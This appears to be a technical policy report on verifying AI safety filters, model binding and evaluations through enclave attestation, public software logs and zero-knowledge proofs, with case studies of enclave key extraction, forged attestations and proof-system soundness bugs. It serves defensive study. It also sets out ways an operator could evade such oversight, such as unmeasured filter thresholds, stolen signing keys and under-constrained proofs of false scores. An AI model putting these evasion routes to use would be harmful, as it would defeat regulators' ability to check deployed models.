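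The Telegram demonstration has another gap because its signed hash covers the reply but not the request. A developer could therefore present a signed "Yes, that's safe" from one conversation as the answer to a question in another. The full protocol prevents this by hashing both the request and the reply.

### Four claims about one filter

A laboratory that says its filter is on could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

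| Claim | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server loaded the filter | Yes, if the measurement covers it | No | Only indirectly |
| The filter processed this request | Yes, if the signed hash covers the request and reply | Yes | No |
| The filter processes every request | Only if nothing else can run the model | Only for requests in a complete log | Can reveal frequent gaps |
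| The filter stops what it should | No | No | Yes, approximately |

For a single request, a zero-knowledge proof would show that the filter behind a published commitment approves the exchange. The laboratory could wait until after the exchange to run the filter, but it could produce the proof only if the filter approved. The filter could stay secret, so attackers couldn't practise on a copy. The main obstacle is speed. At Attestable's reported speed, a proof about a 500-token exchange would take over nine seconds for a 31-billion-parameter model. Proofs for a smaller filter should be faster.

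Only testing can show whether the filter works. Attestation makes the test more useful by showing that the deployed version is the one that passed.

It is harder to prove that a safeguard runs on every request. With Proof-of-Guardrail, each user can ask for a proof about their own replies. This works for a fact-checking filter, because the user wants the filter to run. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon would welcome a reply without a proof and wouldn't report it. By contrast, a cryptocurrency exchange that leaves a customer off its books risks a complaint from that customer.

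A regulator could use undercover accounts to send requests that the provider's filter should block. If 1% of requests skip the filter at random, 300 such requests have a 95% chance of including at least one that skips it. But a provider might exempt only certain customers, such as a large company with its own contract, and ordinary test accounts would not reveal that.

A stronger method is to encrypt the model's weights and release the key only to enclaves whose measurement includes the filter. Then a second, unreported machine without the filter can't run the model. Gloria Z argues that building safeguards into the serving program in this way could prevent misuse without anyone collecting users' chats.

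But the laboratory trained the model, so it probably has an unencrypted copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) suggests that the owner of a dangerous model may want to seal the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner can't read them directly. This is meant to prevent theft, but sealing the weights would also make it much harder to run the model without its filter. The laboratory would presumably have to do all its training inside enclaves.

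### Tying an answer to a tested model

Most businesses use a large model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive replies. The reply usually includes a model name, but the provider could put that name on any model's output.

A customer can send test questions and compare the scores with published ones, which might expose a crude substitution. But a safety test wouldn't have distinguished Schnabl and colleagues' compressed Llama model from the original, because the two gave toxic answers at almost the same rate, even though the compressed model did noticeably worse on general knowledge. A provider that recognises the test questions could also send only those to the original model.

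Model binding requires evidence from inside the server. An evaluator first publishes a test result together with a hash of the weights. Later, an attested program hashes the weights it loads to answer the public, and the enclave signs that hash along with the hash of each request and reply. Anyone who trusts the enclave can then check that an answer came from the tested weights. Ansari notes that such evidence also shows when someone has retrained a model to remove its safety training, a change that an output filter may miss.

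In practice, the weights are only part of what determines an answer, and providers change the rest often.

An update to the operating system changes its measurement even if it doesn't affect the model. If the attestation has separate hashes for the operating system, the serving program and the weights, an auditor can see that only the first has changed and may not need to repeat the test. With a single hash for everything, the auditor couldn't tell a security fix from a new model.

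A system prompt, the hidden instructions that the provider adds before a conversation, can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The same model might refuse a request under one prompt and answer it under another. The evaluator therefore has to test the model with the prompt used in the public version, and the attestation has to include that prompt's hash.

A service might route easy requests to a small, cheap model and difficult ones to a large model. If 90% of requests go to the small model, the large model's score is a poor measure of the answers the public gets. The attestation therefore has to cover the routing program and every model it can route to, and the evaluator has to test all of those models, preferably through the router.

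### Public logs of software versions

Apple and WhatsApp already have users' phones check what software their servers are running, although the purpose is to protect privacy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the measurement of every software release in a public log and can't remove an entry without being detected. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurement is in the log can read it.

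Without a log, a provider could give one person a special version of the software with a genuine attestation, and that person couldn't tell that everyone else got a different one. If the phone refuses to connect to unlogged software, the provider has to publish the special version's measurement before that person can use it. A bad version can still run once it is logged. Apple promises to release the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so outsiders may not be able to examine a new version until it has been in use for weeks.

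Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026), Apple promises a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Some components also need attestations that depend on two independent vendors, so that compromising one vendor isn't enough to make a phone accept a false attestation.

WhatsApp uses a similar design to summarise messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the internet company Cloudflare keeps the log. The log is a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, so users depend more on Cloudflare's honesty. It has separate entries for operating systems, serving programs, models, system prompts and the thresholds for integrity checks.

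Old entries expire after weeks for operating systems and months for models. Meta can withdraw a version sooner by adding it to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Each list stays valid for 24 hours, so a server that keeps presenting an old list could continue using a withdrawn version for up to a day.

Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs but keeps the models and system prompts private. An outsider can see that a prompt has changed but can't read the new version. An auditor with private access can review some of what outsiders can't see. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, included the prompts for the summarising model and for an "output guard" model in its review of the service. If an auditor publishes the hashes of the prompts it has read, anyone can later check whether Meta is still using them.

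### Settings that escaped the measurement

These checks are only as reliable as the measurement. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

One flaw was that the server loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken the measurement. A setting in Linux can make programs load extra code when they start. An insider at Meta could have used it to add code that copied every message to another server, and the attestation would still have looked normal.

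Another problem was that the measurement didn't include the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device with access to the enclave's memory, and the operating system would have let that device read users' messages.

The same kind of gap could disable a safety filter without any malicious code. Suppose a filter gives each reply a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. If the threshold is in an unmeasured file, the operator can raise it to 1, and the approved filter will still run on every request but block nothing. WhatsApp's log now has an entry for thresholds, which is the right precaution.

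Trail of Bits also found that the attestation contained no random number from the user's phone. Without one, an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have stolen its keys and reused its old attestation indefinitely on a fake server.

Meta fixed all of these. It now rejects dangerous settings, and tampering with the hardware tables changes the measurement. By launch it had resolved 16 of the 28 problems fully and four partly, and had chosen not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits expects other companies' enclaves to have similar flaws. A regulator should therefore ask for a list of everything that can affect the filter's decisions, and check that each item is either included in the measurement or unable to weaken the filter.

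### An auditor in a box

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss someone who splits a dangerous request into many harmless-looking ones. Finding that person requires searching stored conversations, which users may not want a laboratory or regulator to read. A 2026 proposal for an "auditor in a box" would have an open language model do the search inside an enclave.

1. The laboratory and the auditor sign a plan that sets out the permitted questions, the model, the code and the form of the answer.
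2. The laboratory encrypts the conversations with a key that only the attested program can use.
3. The program checks that a question fits the plan, decrypts the conversations and has the model read them.
4. A simple piece of code releases only the agreed answer, such as yes or no.

A regulator could check a live filter by getting one yes-or-no answer a week. A stronger, slower model would reread the week's conversations and report whether the filter had missed more than an agreed number of dangerous replies. These answers would reveal at most 52 bits a year, less than seven characters of text. They would also provide evidence from real use, which a test with invented prompts can't.

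The model in the enclave can make mistakes too. Since anyone can download it, a dishonest laboratory could practise on a copy to find text that makes it wrongly give a clean result. Choosing at random among several models would make this harder. If the model raises a false alarm, the laboratory can submit further evidence inside the enclave, and a public record of failed appeals would expose a laboratory that kept trying new excuses.

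The box also reads only the conversations that the laboratory stores in it, so a human auditor with access to the laboratory's systems would have to return regularly to check that the box still receives all the real traffic. An early prototype can run example plans from start to finish, but it isn't secure yet because anyone can sign in as both sides.

### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari rated how close 20 mechanisms for governing models in use are to deployment, based mainly on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered in May 2026. Fifteen count as deployable now. The rating means that a major provider already sells the underlying technology, and not that a regulator could rely on it. Six of the 20 bear directly on safeguards and model binding:

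| Mechanism | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on outputs | Deployable now | Evidence for outsiders that they run |
| Signed records of reasoning and tool use | Deployable now | Signatures that outsiders can use to verify a record's origin |
| Reports of test results | Deployable now | Independent or cryptographic evidence |
| Attested enclaves | About 2–3 years | An option to use them through the main APIs |
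| Certificates tying each output to its input and weights | About 5–10 years | Any commercial version |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output | About 5–10 years | Much faster proofs |

For enclaves, Ansari blames the providers' product decisions, not the technology. Apple's and WhatsApp's services support this view, since both already use attested enclaves to serve the public. The estimate for zero-knowledge proofs may be too pessimistic, given Attestable's reported speed and Anthropic's work on its own system. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious about signed records.

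The ratings depend heavily on who might cheat. Ansari considers output filters adequate against a provider or user with few resources, but inadequate against a moderately capable provider, which can switch them off. Against a government that runs the model itself, Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate. The other three, attested enclaves, signed records and limits on the number of requests, offer only partial protection.

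## Forged attestations and what trust in an enclave rests on

Everything an enclave proves depends on a signing key inside a chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with access to a server obtain that key.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes equipment that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. An earlier research project had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and a hobbyist's tools. They used it to obtain signing keys from Intel servers that had every security update and that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted.

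They could then sign attestations for software that no enclave had loaded. One forgery contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum. The team also ran GPU work outside any enclave while passing NVIDIA's attestation, and showed they could present an attestation from another computer's GPU as their own. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes their explanation that NVIDIA's system relies on the enclave in the main processor.

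The weakness comes from a design compromise. Intel's earlier enclaves on PCs could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte, the server versions use simpler encryption that produces the same result whenever the same data is written to the same place in memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change this with an update, so the affected processors will always have the weakness.

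### When the prover holds the machine

Neither chip maker promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for the same reason, the company plans no mitigations.

This is a reasonable position for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly worries that an administrator might copy her data over the network. To attack the hardware, someone would have to get into the building, and the forum post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. The cloud company also has little reason to attack one customer, and would risk losing a large business if it did.

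A regulator may have none of these protections. The laboratory might own the servers and employ the guards, and it has a strong interest in the result of the test. Google was in this position in the Gemini pilot. A dishonest laboratory could use a key from one spare machine to sign attestations for programs running on any processor, so it wouldn't have to tamper with the servers that do the work.

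Intel's attestations identify the individual processor, so if a laboratory used one key for everything, a regulator who counted the attestations could notice one server apparently doing the work of a thousand. Counting wouldn't expose a laboratory that faked a single evaluation.

Four weeks before the disclosure, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI had already warned in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that enclaves are too weak to stop a hostile administrator who makes a targeted attack, even without physical access. The agency still recommends them as an extra layer of defence, but it advises customers who fear their provider to choose one they trust or to use their own hardware. It also notes that none of the main server enclaves has been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

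### What a forgery would change

A forged attestation looks normal to the regulator because the signature is valid, the certificates lead back to Intel, and the measurement is on the approved list. Suppose a laboratory reports that the model behind its published commitment gave harmful answers to 2% of an evaluator's prompts. With a stolen key, the laboratory could sign that result after testing a different model, or without running any test. It could also sign a statement with each public reply, falsely saying that a safety filter had approved the reply.

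A forgery can also expose secrets. In a double-blind test, an evaluator who accepted a false attestation would send the questions to an ordinary server, where the laboratory could read them. Researchers used WireTap, a related attack from September 2025, to forge an attestation and join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves. They then received the secret seed that the network's members share.

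### What the regulator has to trust

Physical custody is one of five things that have to hold before an attestation means anything.

| What the regulator trusts | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The vendor's key-signing authority | Someone certifies a false key and needs no chip at all |
| Chip design and manufacture | One flaw or hidden change exposes every chip of that type |
| Firmware | The operator reads the enclave or forges its reports |
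| Physical custody | Someone at the machine extracts its keys |
| The list of revoked keys | A key that the vendor knows is stolen still works |

The signing authority is the hardest of these to check. Intel certifies each machine's key, and Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify such keys could in principle produce valid attestations for any software. The forum post's author thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the secret root keys of the chips they ship, though he calls this speculative. If so, the US government could demand the keys with a national security letter, which forbids the recipient from revealing the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 such letters in 2023.

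A laboratory can't force Intel to hand over keys, so this is mainly a worry for foreign governments checking an American laboratory.

### The attacks of 2026

Physical custody is not enough if the operator can break the enclave through software. Researchers disclosed at least six attacks on server enclaves in 2026, and only one needs physical access.

| Disclosed | Attack | Processors | Access needed | Result |
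|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | StackWarp | AMD | Control of the host's software | Runs the attacker's code inside an enclave |
| April | Fabricked | AMD | Control of the host's software | Reads the enclave and forges attestations |
| May | BadFuse | AMD, 2021 generation | Control of the host's software | Forges attestations |
| September | DDRop | Intel and AMD | The same, plus brief physical access | Feeds the enclave old data; forges attestations on Intel |
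| November | Mior | AMD | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Reads and alters the enclave; forges attestations |
| November | Skyfall | AMD | Control of the hypervisor | Reads the enclave |

With StackWarp, an operator could make an enclave run something other than the software it loaded. This would be a problem for a regulator because the attestation would still be genuine and would correctly identify the loaded software.

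*DDRop* makes the physical attack cheaper and harder to notice. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that takes minutes to install and lets the memory run at full speed, whereas earlier equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down. The cost is under $200, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

Vendors treat software attacks differently from physical ones and try to fix them. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and AMD had patches for three generations of processors when the flaw became public in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the lowest firmware version that a patched machine should report, so a regulator can reject attestations from older firmware.

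The fix for Mior is taking longer. AMD's first firmware update dates from August, but the company planned to give server makers the rest of the fix only in December, a month after *Mior* (2026) became widely known. Customers then have to wait for their server maker to pass it on.

A regulator who checks the version number also assumes that an attacker can't fake it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's 2021 processors derive their signing keys, which let them forge attestations for any firmware version. A regulator might reasonably refuse attestations from that generation altogether.

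### Stolen keys and old results

Vendors can revoke a stolen key. Intel publishes a list of revoked machine certificates, and a regulator has to check the current list each time it verifies an attestation. But this works only if Intel knows the key was stolen, and a laboratory that had secretly extracted one wouldn't report it. Intel could instead revoke every machine vulnerable to the attack, but that would mean giving up on enclaves in the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and in the Xeon 6.

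Revocation also casts doubt on past results. Suppose a machine attested to an evaluation in March 2026, and in 2028 a former employee reveals that the laboratory once extracted the machine's key. The result is sound if the laboratory extracted the key after March 2026, but if it did so earlier, it could have invented the result. The regulator may have no way to find out when the extraction happened.

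Someone with the key could also sign a new report today and claim that it dates from 2026. To rule this out, the regulator could put a hash of every report in a public log on the day it arrives. The log would prove that a report existed by that day, but not that the key was still secret then.

The damage from a forged attestation depends on whether anyone can repeat the attested work. If the laboratory still has the committed weights, an evaluator can run the same test on another machine, but nobody can check now whether a filter was running last year. An attested record of past behaviour therefore needs support from a different kind of evidence, such as hashes of network traffic that an outsider recorded at the time.

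### Keeping the machine out of the laboratory's hands

The most direct remedy is to run the test somewhere the laboratory can't reach. A third party that both sides trust could host the machine, and each side could fit its own seals and cameras. If the regulator hosted it instead, the regulator could extract the weights.

This is practical for evaluations, since Pour Demain's test of a very large model needed only eight GPUs, but much less practical for a public service that runs on tens of thousands of GPUs in the provider's own buildings.

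The host's staff would still be a risk. KU Leuven (2025) warned that maintenance workers could carry out Battering RAM, another physical attack from 2025, without leaving a trace. According to the forum post, such an attack would be hard to hide at a large cloud company because too many people would have to know about it. Both may be right, since several employees could know about an attack that left no trace on the machine. A host with many staff and good whistleblower protection seems safer than a small one.

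### Approved machines and proof of location

After TEE.fail, the blockchain projects that rely on enclaves stopped accepting machines on the basis of a valid attestation alone, if they ever did. Chuang and colleagues report that several are introducing lists of individual processors in places known to be secure, so that no other processor can obtain the network's secrets.

A regulator could keep such a list, but somebody would have to inspect the machines. The 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 would fill 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each. At ten minutes per server, one inspector would need about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The inspector would also have to seal the servers or return regularly, because a laboratory could open one the next day. Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain companies, uses human witnesses in this way. Its checks on each processor are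 unlikely to scale, according to the forum post.

An attestation normally doesn't show where the machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its enclaves, and the forum post's author says he could run the firmware in his basement and produce an attestation that looks as if it came from Google's data centre.

Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), who all work at Intel, propose a partial solution in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. Under their draft standard, a cloud company or other owner signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to it. The regulator learns who operates the machine by comparing the processor's identity in this statement with the one in the attestation.

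The statement names the server's owner but not its location, so it is useful only if the regulator trusts the owner to guard the building. If the owner is the laboratory, the statement only confirms that the laboratory controls the server, which is the problem. The statement can also go out of date. Intel's software makes it valid for five years by default, though the draft recommends shorter periods, and the format has no built-in way to cancel it early. A server sold after a year could therefore still appear to be in the original owner's data centre.

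Even when a machine's location has been verified, data meant for it may go to another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that an attacker can divert a connection meant to end inside an attested enclave. The user then checks a legitimate server but sends her data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. WhatsApp's private AI service is among the affected systems. An evaluator could likewise verify a machine at a neutral site and unknowingly send the questions to a different one.

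### Several vendors

Repeating a test on enclaves from several makers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, makes a score harder to fake but the weights easier to steal. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three enclaves, independently of the others. Faking the same score on all three requires breaking every one, and the chance of that is 1 in 8,000. Stealing the weights requires breaking only one, so the chance of theft rises from 5% with a single enclave to about 14% with three.

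The first number is too optimistic if the laboratory holds all three machines. Attacks from the past year can forge attestations from both Intel and AMD, so someone willing to cheat on one would probably cheat on the other. The machines therefore need different hosts as well as different makers. Even then, large models would probably run on NVIDIA GPUs in all three machines, so they would still have one vendor in common.

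Requiring two vendors' signatures for the same machine, as Apple does for parts of its service, avoids making extra copies of the weights, but it doesn't protect secrets inside a real enclave that the attacker can read.

### Open chip designs

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with enclaves is that hardware is hard to audit, and favours chips whose designs anyone can inspect. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security components, and some open designs are in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Experts from rival countries could look for flaws and back doors in the same published files, but they would still need evidence that the factory had built what the files describe.

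Openness alone wouldn't have prevented TEE.fail. The attack exploited a known design compromise in memory encryption, and a chip with an open design and the same encryption would have the same weakness.

The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on hardware that would resist attacks by whoever holds it. One of its projects is a signing chip that doesn't store its key but regenerates it from tiny physical variations in its silicon, which probing tends to destroy. According to the forum post, the chip alone is a four-year programme, and the full enclave processor still needs a feasibility study. That processor would also need memory encryption strong enough to stop someone from watching or replaying its traffic. Chuang and colleagues say that combining such encryption with a terabyte of protected memory needs further research.

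## False proofs and what trust in a proof system rests on

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on who made or guards the server, but it can still pass verification when its statement is false. Soundness is a property of the mathematical design, but a regulator runs software written from that design. A valid proof is convincing only if the constraints express the claim, the code follows the design, the public parameters come from a sound setup (if the system needs one), and the mathematical assumptions hold. Each of these conditions has failed in real systems, mostly in cryptocurrencies, where a false proof can create money.

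### Values missing from a hash at Solana

Solana, a large blockchain, lets users hide the amounts they send. The sender proves in zero knowledge that she has enough money and that the sums add up. The feature launched on the main network on 8 April 2025, according to Quicknode's *Confidential Balance Token Extensions* (2025). Eight days later, a researcher reported that the program that checks these proofs would accept forged ones.

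The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* says that an attacker could have created unlimited tokens or withdrawn tokens from any account. The program applied the Fiat-Shamir method incorrectly. It left some of the prover's values out of the hash that produces the random challenge, so an attacker could choose those values after learning the challenge. Auditors had already reviewed the program. The network's operators installed a fix within two days.

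In June, a researcher at the security firm zkSecurity found a similar mistake in the proofs about fees. A token's issuer might charge 1% of each transfer, up to a maximum of 2 tokens. To keep the amount secret, the sender proves that the fee is either the right percentage or the maximum, without revealing which. In this kind of proof, the prover chooses part of the challenge. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that this part was missing from the hash. The fix added one line of code. The mistake is easy to make because challenges normally come from the verifier and don't need hashing.

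This time Solana switched the feature off. Reviews by Code4rena (2025) and zkSecurity found no serious flaws, and the feature returned on 17 June 2026, Solana Compass reported. If the second flaw was there at launch, it was present for about nine weeks.

No theft through either flaw is known, but this is weak evidence about how attackers would treat a more valuable target, since the Solana Foundation's second *Post Mortem* (2025) says that no real volume was moving through the feature. zkSecurity adds that victims of the second flaw could have detected it, because the receiver and the token's authority can decrypt the amounts.

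### A faulty setup at Zcash

Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in October 2016, uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much. On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind it, found an error that would have let an attacker create unlimited coins.

The error was in the setup. Zcash's proof system at the time needed public parameters computed from a secret random number, and anyone who knew that number could forge proofs. Developers usually handle this with a setup ceremony, in which several people each contribute a random number and then destroy it. If at least one of them is honest, nobody can reconstruct the combined secret. A regulator could take part in the ceremony and would then have to trust only its own contribution.

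The Zcash ceremony followed a published paper that contained a mistake, so it produced some extra values regardless of whether the participants were honest. A cheating prover could use these values to turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another, according to the vulnerability database OSV (2019). The Block's *Zcash Company discloses fixes to counterfeit vulnerability on the Zcash network* (2019) reports that anyone with the record of the ceremony had what they needed to do this.

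The company fixed the flaw in October 2018 and disclosed it the following February. Hackett (2019) reports in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* that the company saw no sign of abuse but conceded that it couldn't be certain. A false proof looks just like a true one, because neither reveals anything about the coins behind it.

Only four people at Zcash knew about the flaw until the fix was in place. They then warned two other projects that used the same cryptography, and at least one smaller project was apparently still vulnerable on the day of the announcement. Regulators could face the same problem if several AI laboratories shared one proof system. A laboratory that learned of a flaw before the regulator did could use it to forge a proof.

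### Constraints that are too loose

Orchard, a newer part of Zcash, needs no setup ceremony, but it had a different flaw from its launch in May 2022 until June 2026. The flaw was in the constraints, the small equations that the secret data has to satisfy. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, by Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, reports that one step was "under-constrained", so a multiplication check could pass with false inputs. Hornby, the security engineer who found the flaw, used it to create unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

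A missing constraint can let a laboratory prove a false result. Suppose a model scores 17 points on 5 questions in a test of dangerous knowledge, where the laboratory might want a low score. The laboratory has to prove the average, rounded down to a whole number. Division is awkward in a proof system, so the laboratory supplies the average, 3, and the remainder, 2. The constraints check that 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 and that the remainder is less than 5. If the programmer forgets the second check, the laboratory can claim an average of 1 with a remainder of 12, because 1 × 5 + 12 is also 17.

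Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the missing check, since honest software always supplies 3 and 2. The opposite mistake, a constraint that is too strict, is much less dangerous because it makes honest proofs fail, and users report the failures.

Loose constraints are the most common serious problem. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities from real proof systems. Most were in the constraints, and nearly all of those made it possible to prove something false. Often a programmer had computed a value correctly but never constrained it, or had reused a component without the input checks it needed.

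As in 2018, cryptography alone can't show whether anyone used the Orchard flaw, but Zcash can limit the damage by counting coins. It has opened a new pool, Ironwood, with a "turnstile" that caps how much can leave the old one, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*. Suppose users put 100 coins into the old pool and an attacker forged 10 more. The turnstile lets out only 100. If the attacker withdraws the forged coins early, the last honest owners won't be able to withdraw 10 of theirs.

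Some owners of coins in the old pool have probably lost their keys, so their coins will never leave, and forged coins could leave in their place. The pool could therefore empty without an excess even if someone had used the flaw, although Galaxy, an investment firm, argues that this outcome would prove nobody did.

An AI regulator has no total it can check for signs of false proofs, but it can ask for a new proof once a flaw in the proof system is fixed. A laboratory that has kept the committed weights and the test can then prove the same score again. Regulators could require laboratories to keep those files for several years. This would be easy for a test score and much harder for a training run.

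### A program that predicts its own inspection

Solana's programmers had applied the Fiat-Shamir method incorrectly, but in January 2025 three researchers showed that a system could accept a false statement even when it applied the method as designed.

Cryptographers proved in 1996 that the method is secure if the hash function behaves like a source of pure randomness. A real hash function, however, is a fixed program that anyone can run. In the early 2000s, researchers designed artificial proof systems that failed because of this difference, but many programmers assumed that no practical system would fail this way, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025). *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, attacked a practical system based on GKR, a method for proving that a program produces a certain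 output from a secret input.

A GKR proof checks the program's calculation at points that depend on a hash. Researchers designed a program that works out these points in advance and makes its calculation look right there. They also showed how to hide this program inside any other. A grading program altered this way would still mark every set of answers correctly, but a laboratory could use it to produce a convincing proof of a mark that the program never gave. The attack works with any hash function.

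The attack affected Expander, a commercial proof system that the company Polyhedra also uses to prove the outputs of neural networks. GKR is built from sumcheck, the method that zkLLMPoT uses to check a language model's matrix products. Using sumcheck doesn't by itself make a system vulnerable, because the attack also requires the prover to get a specially written program accepted.

In an AI audit, a regulator could prevent that by writing the grading program itself. Under zkLLMPoT's protocol the laboratory fixes the program, so the auditor would have to read it closely. Testing it on sample answers wouldn't help, because it grades every one accurately. The auditor also couldn't reject every program that contains a hash function, because many honest programs need one to check Merkle trees.

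Polyhedra quickly patched Expander with a change the researchers had suggested, and Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another a month later. The malicious program must contain the hash function to predict the challenges. Both repairs prevent this by requiring the program to be less complex than the hash. This may be hard to achieve for a large language model because its calculation is very long. Rothblum also warns that stopping this attack doesn't rule out others.

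Experts disagree about how dangerous the attack is. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect practical attacks to follow. Thaler told Quanta Magazine that he was more worried in the near term about bugs in how programmers apply the method, and the Solana flaws support his view. Ran Canetti of Boston University considers the attack serious because programmers often modify complex code that is hard to audit, which gives an attacker a chance to insert something malicious. His concern seems relevant to AI laboratories, whose software changes constantly.

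### What AI changes

Hornby found the Orchard flaw on 29 May 2026 using Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Leading cryptographers had missed the flaw for four years. Least Authority, another security firm, has also audited Zcash's code with AI and had people check the findings.

This should make proof systems safer over time, but attackers can search in the same way. For a regulator, the most likely attacker is the laboratory making the proof, which may have a better model than any auditor has. An audit that was thorough in 2025 may therefore need repeating whenever a much stronger model appears.

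AI can also help attack the underlying mathematics. In *Formal Verification*, inferencedraft reports that Anthropic researchers used Claude to develop attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and AES, the most widely used encryption standard, for roughly $100,000 each. Cryptographers call any method that takes less effort than expected an "attack", even if it is far too slow to use, so this doesn't mean that anyone can read messages encrypted with AES.

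Neither attack shows that any proof system is affected. But a laboratory whose models can find such attacks might learn of a weakness in a proof system before anyone else. As with a stolen enclave key, logging the date of each proof wouldn't show whether the laboratory already knew of the weakness on that date.

### Ways to guard against a false proof

A regulator could choose the challenges itself, require proofs from two different systems, or ask for formal verification, which is a computer-checked mathematical proof that the constraints allow only correct answers. Each would help with different flaws:

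| Flaw | Regulator chooses the challenges | Second proof system | Formal verification of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana: values missing from the hash | Prevents it | Catches it, unless both have the same bug | No help |
| Zcash, 2018: faulty setup | No help | Catches it, if the setup is different | No help |
| Orchard: missing constraint | No help | Catches it, if another team wrote the constraints | Catches it |
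| GKR: program predicts the challenges | Prevents it | Probably catches it | No help |

Choosing the challenges is probably the easiest of the three. The regulator's computer sends each random number only after the laboratory has sent the values that number will test, so the laboratory can't predict it. There is also no hash from which a programmer could omit a value. Blockchains can't work this way because thousands of strangers have to check every proof, but an AI laboratory might deal with only a few regulators, though each would need its own session.

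If a regulator requires proofs of the same claim from two proof systems, a laboratory would have to forge both to pass off a false claim. The laboratory can produce both proofs on its own computers, so this doesn't put extra copies of the weights at risk, whereas repeating a test on enclaves from several makers does. But producing a second proof adds work, and the two systems have to be independent. If one team translates the claim into constraints for both, it may leave out the same check twice.

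Formal verification addresses the largest group of known bugs. In June 2026, two consultants from zkSecurity spent a week on the repaired Orchard code and used the proof checker Lean to verify its entire main circuit, or set of constraints. They found no problem affecting the deployed system. They had translated the circuit into Lean by hand with the help of AI, though, and they acknowledge that the circuit they verified may differ from the one Orchard uses. People also hadn't reviewed all the specifications.

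Another approach is to verify a general system once and run many programs on it. SP1 proves that a processor ran an ordinary program correctly, and its constraints describe the processor's instructions. The Ethereum Foundation reports that a verification project covered 62 of these instructions. An audit program could use those constraints without anyone verifying them again. However, proving a large neural network this way would probably be much slower than with a purpose-built system.

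AI now writes many of the Lean proofs, which makes formal verification much cheaper. According to Axiom, a company that uses formal verification on its own proof system, people still need to review the specification and how the code gets into Lean. For example, if a specification states that a model scored at most 20% on a test but does not state the prompt, the laboratory can choose a prompt that makes the model refuse every question. The proof system will then accept the score even if its constraints are perfectly verified.

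## What regulators can already demand

A regulator who worries about false proofs can sometimes demand to see the model. The European Commission has been able to do this with general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for them. A laboratory that offers a proof instead has to explain why the Commission should accept less than it can already demand.

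### Counting up to the EU threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission, describes what the Act requires once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for presumed systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can argue that its model is harmless despite the compute, but it has to make that case itself.

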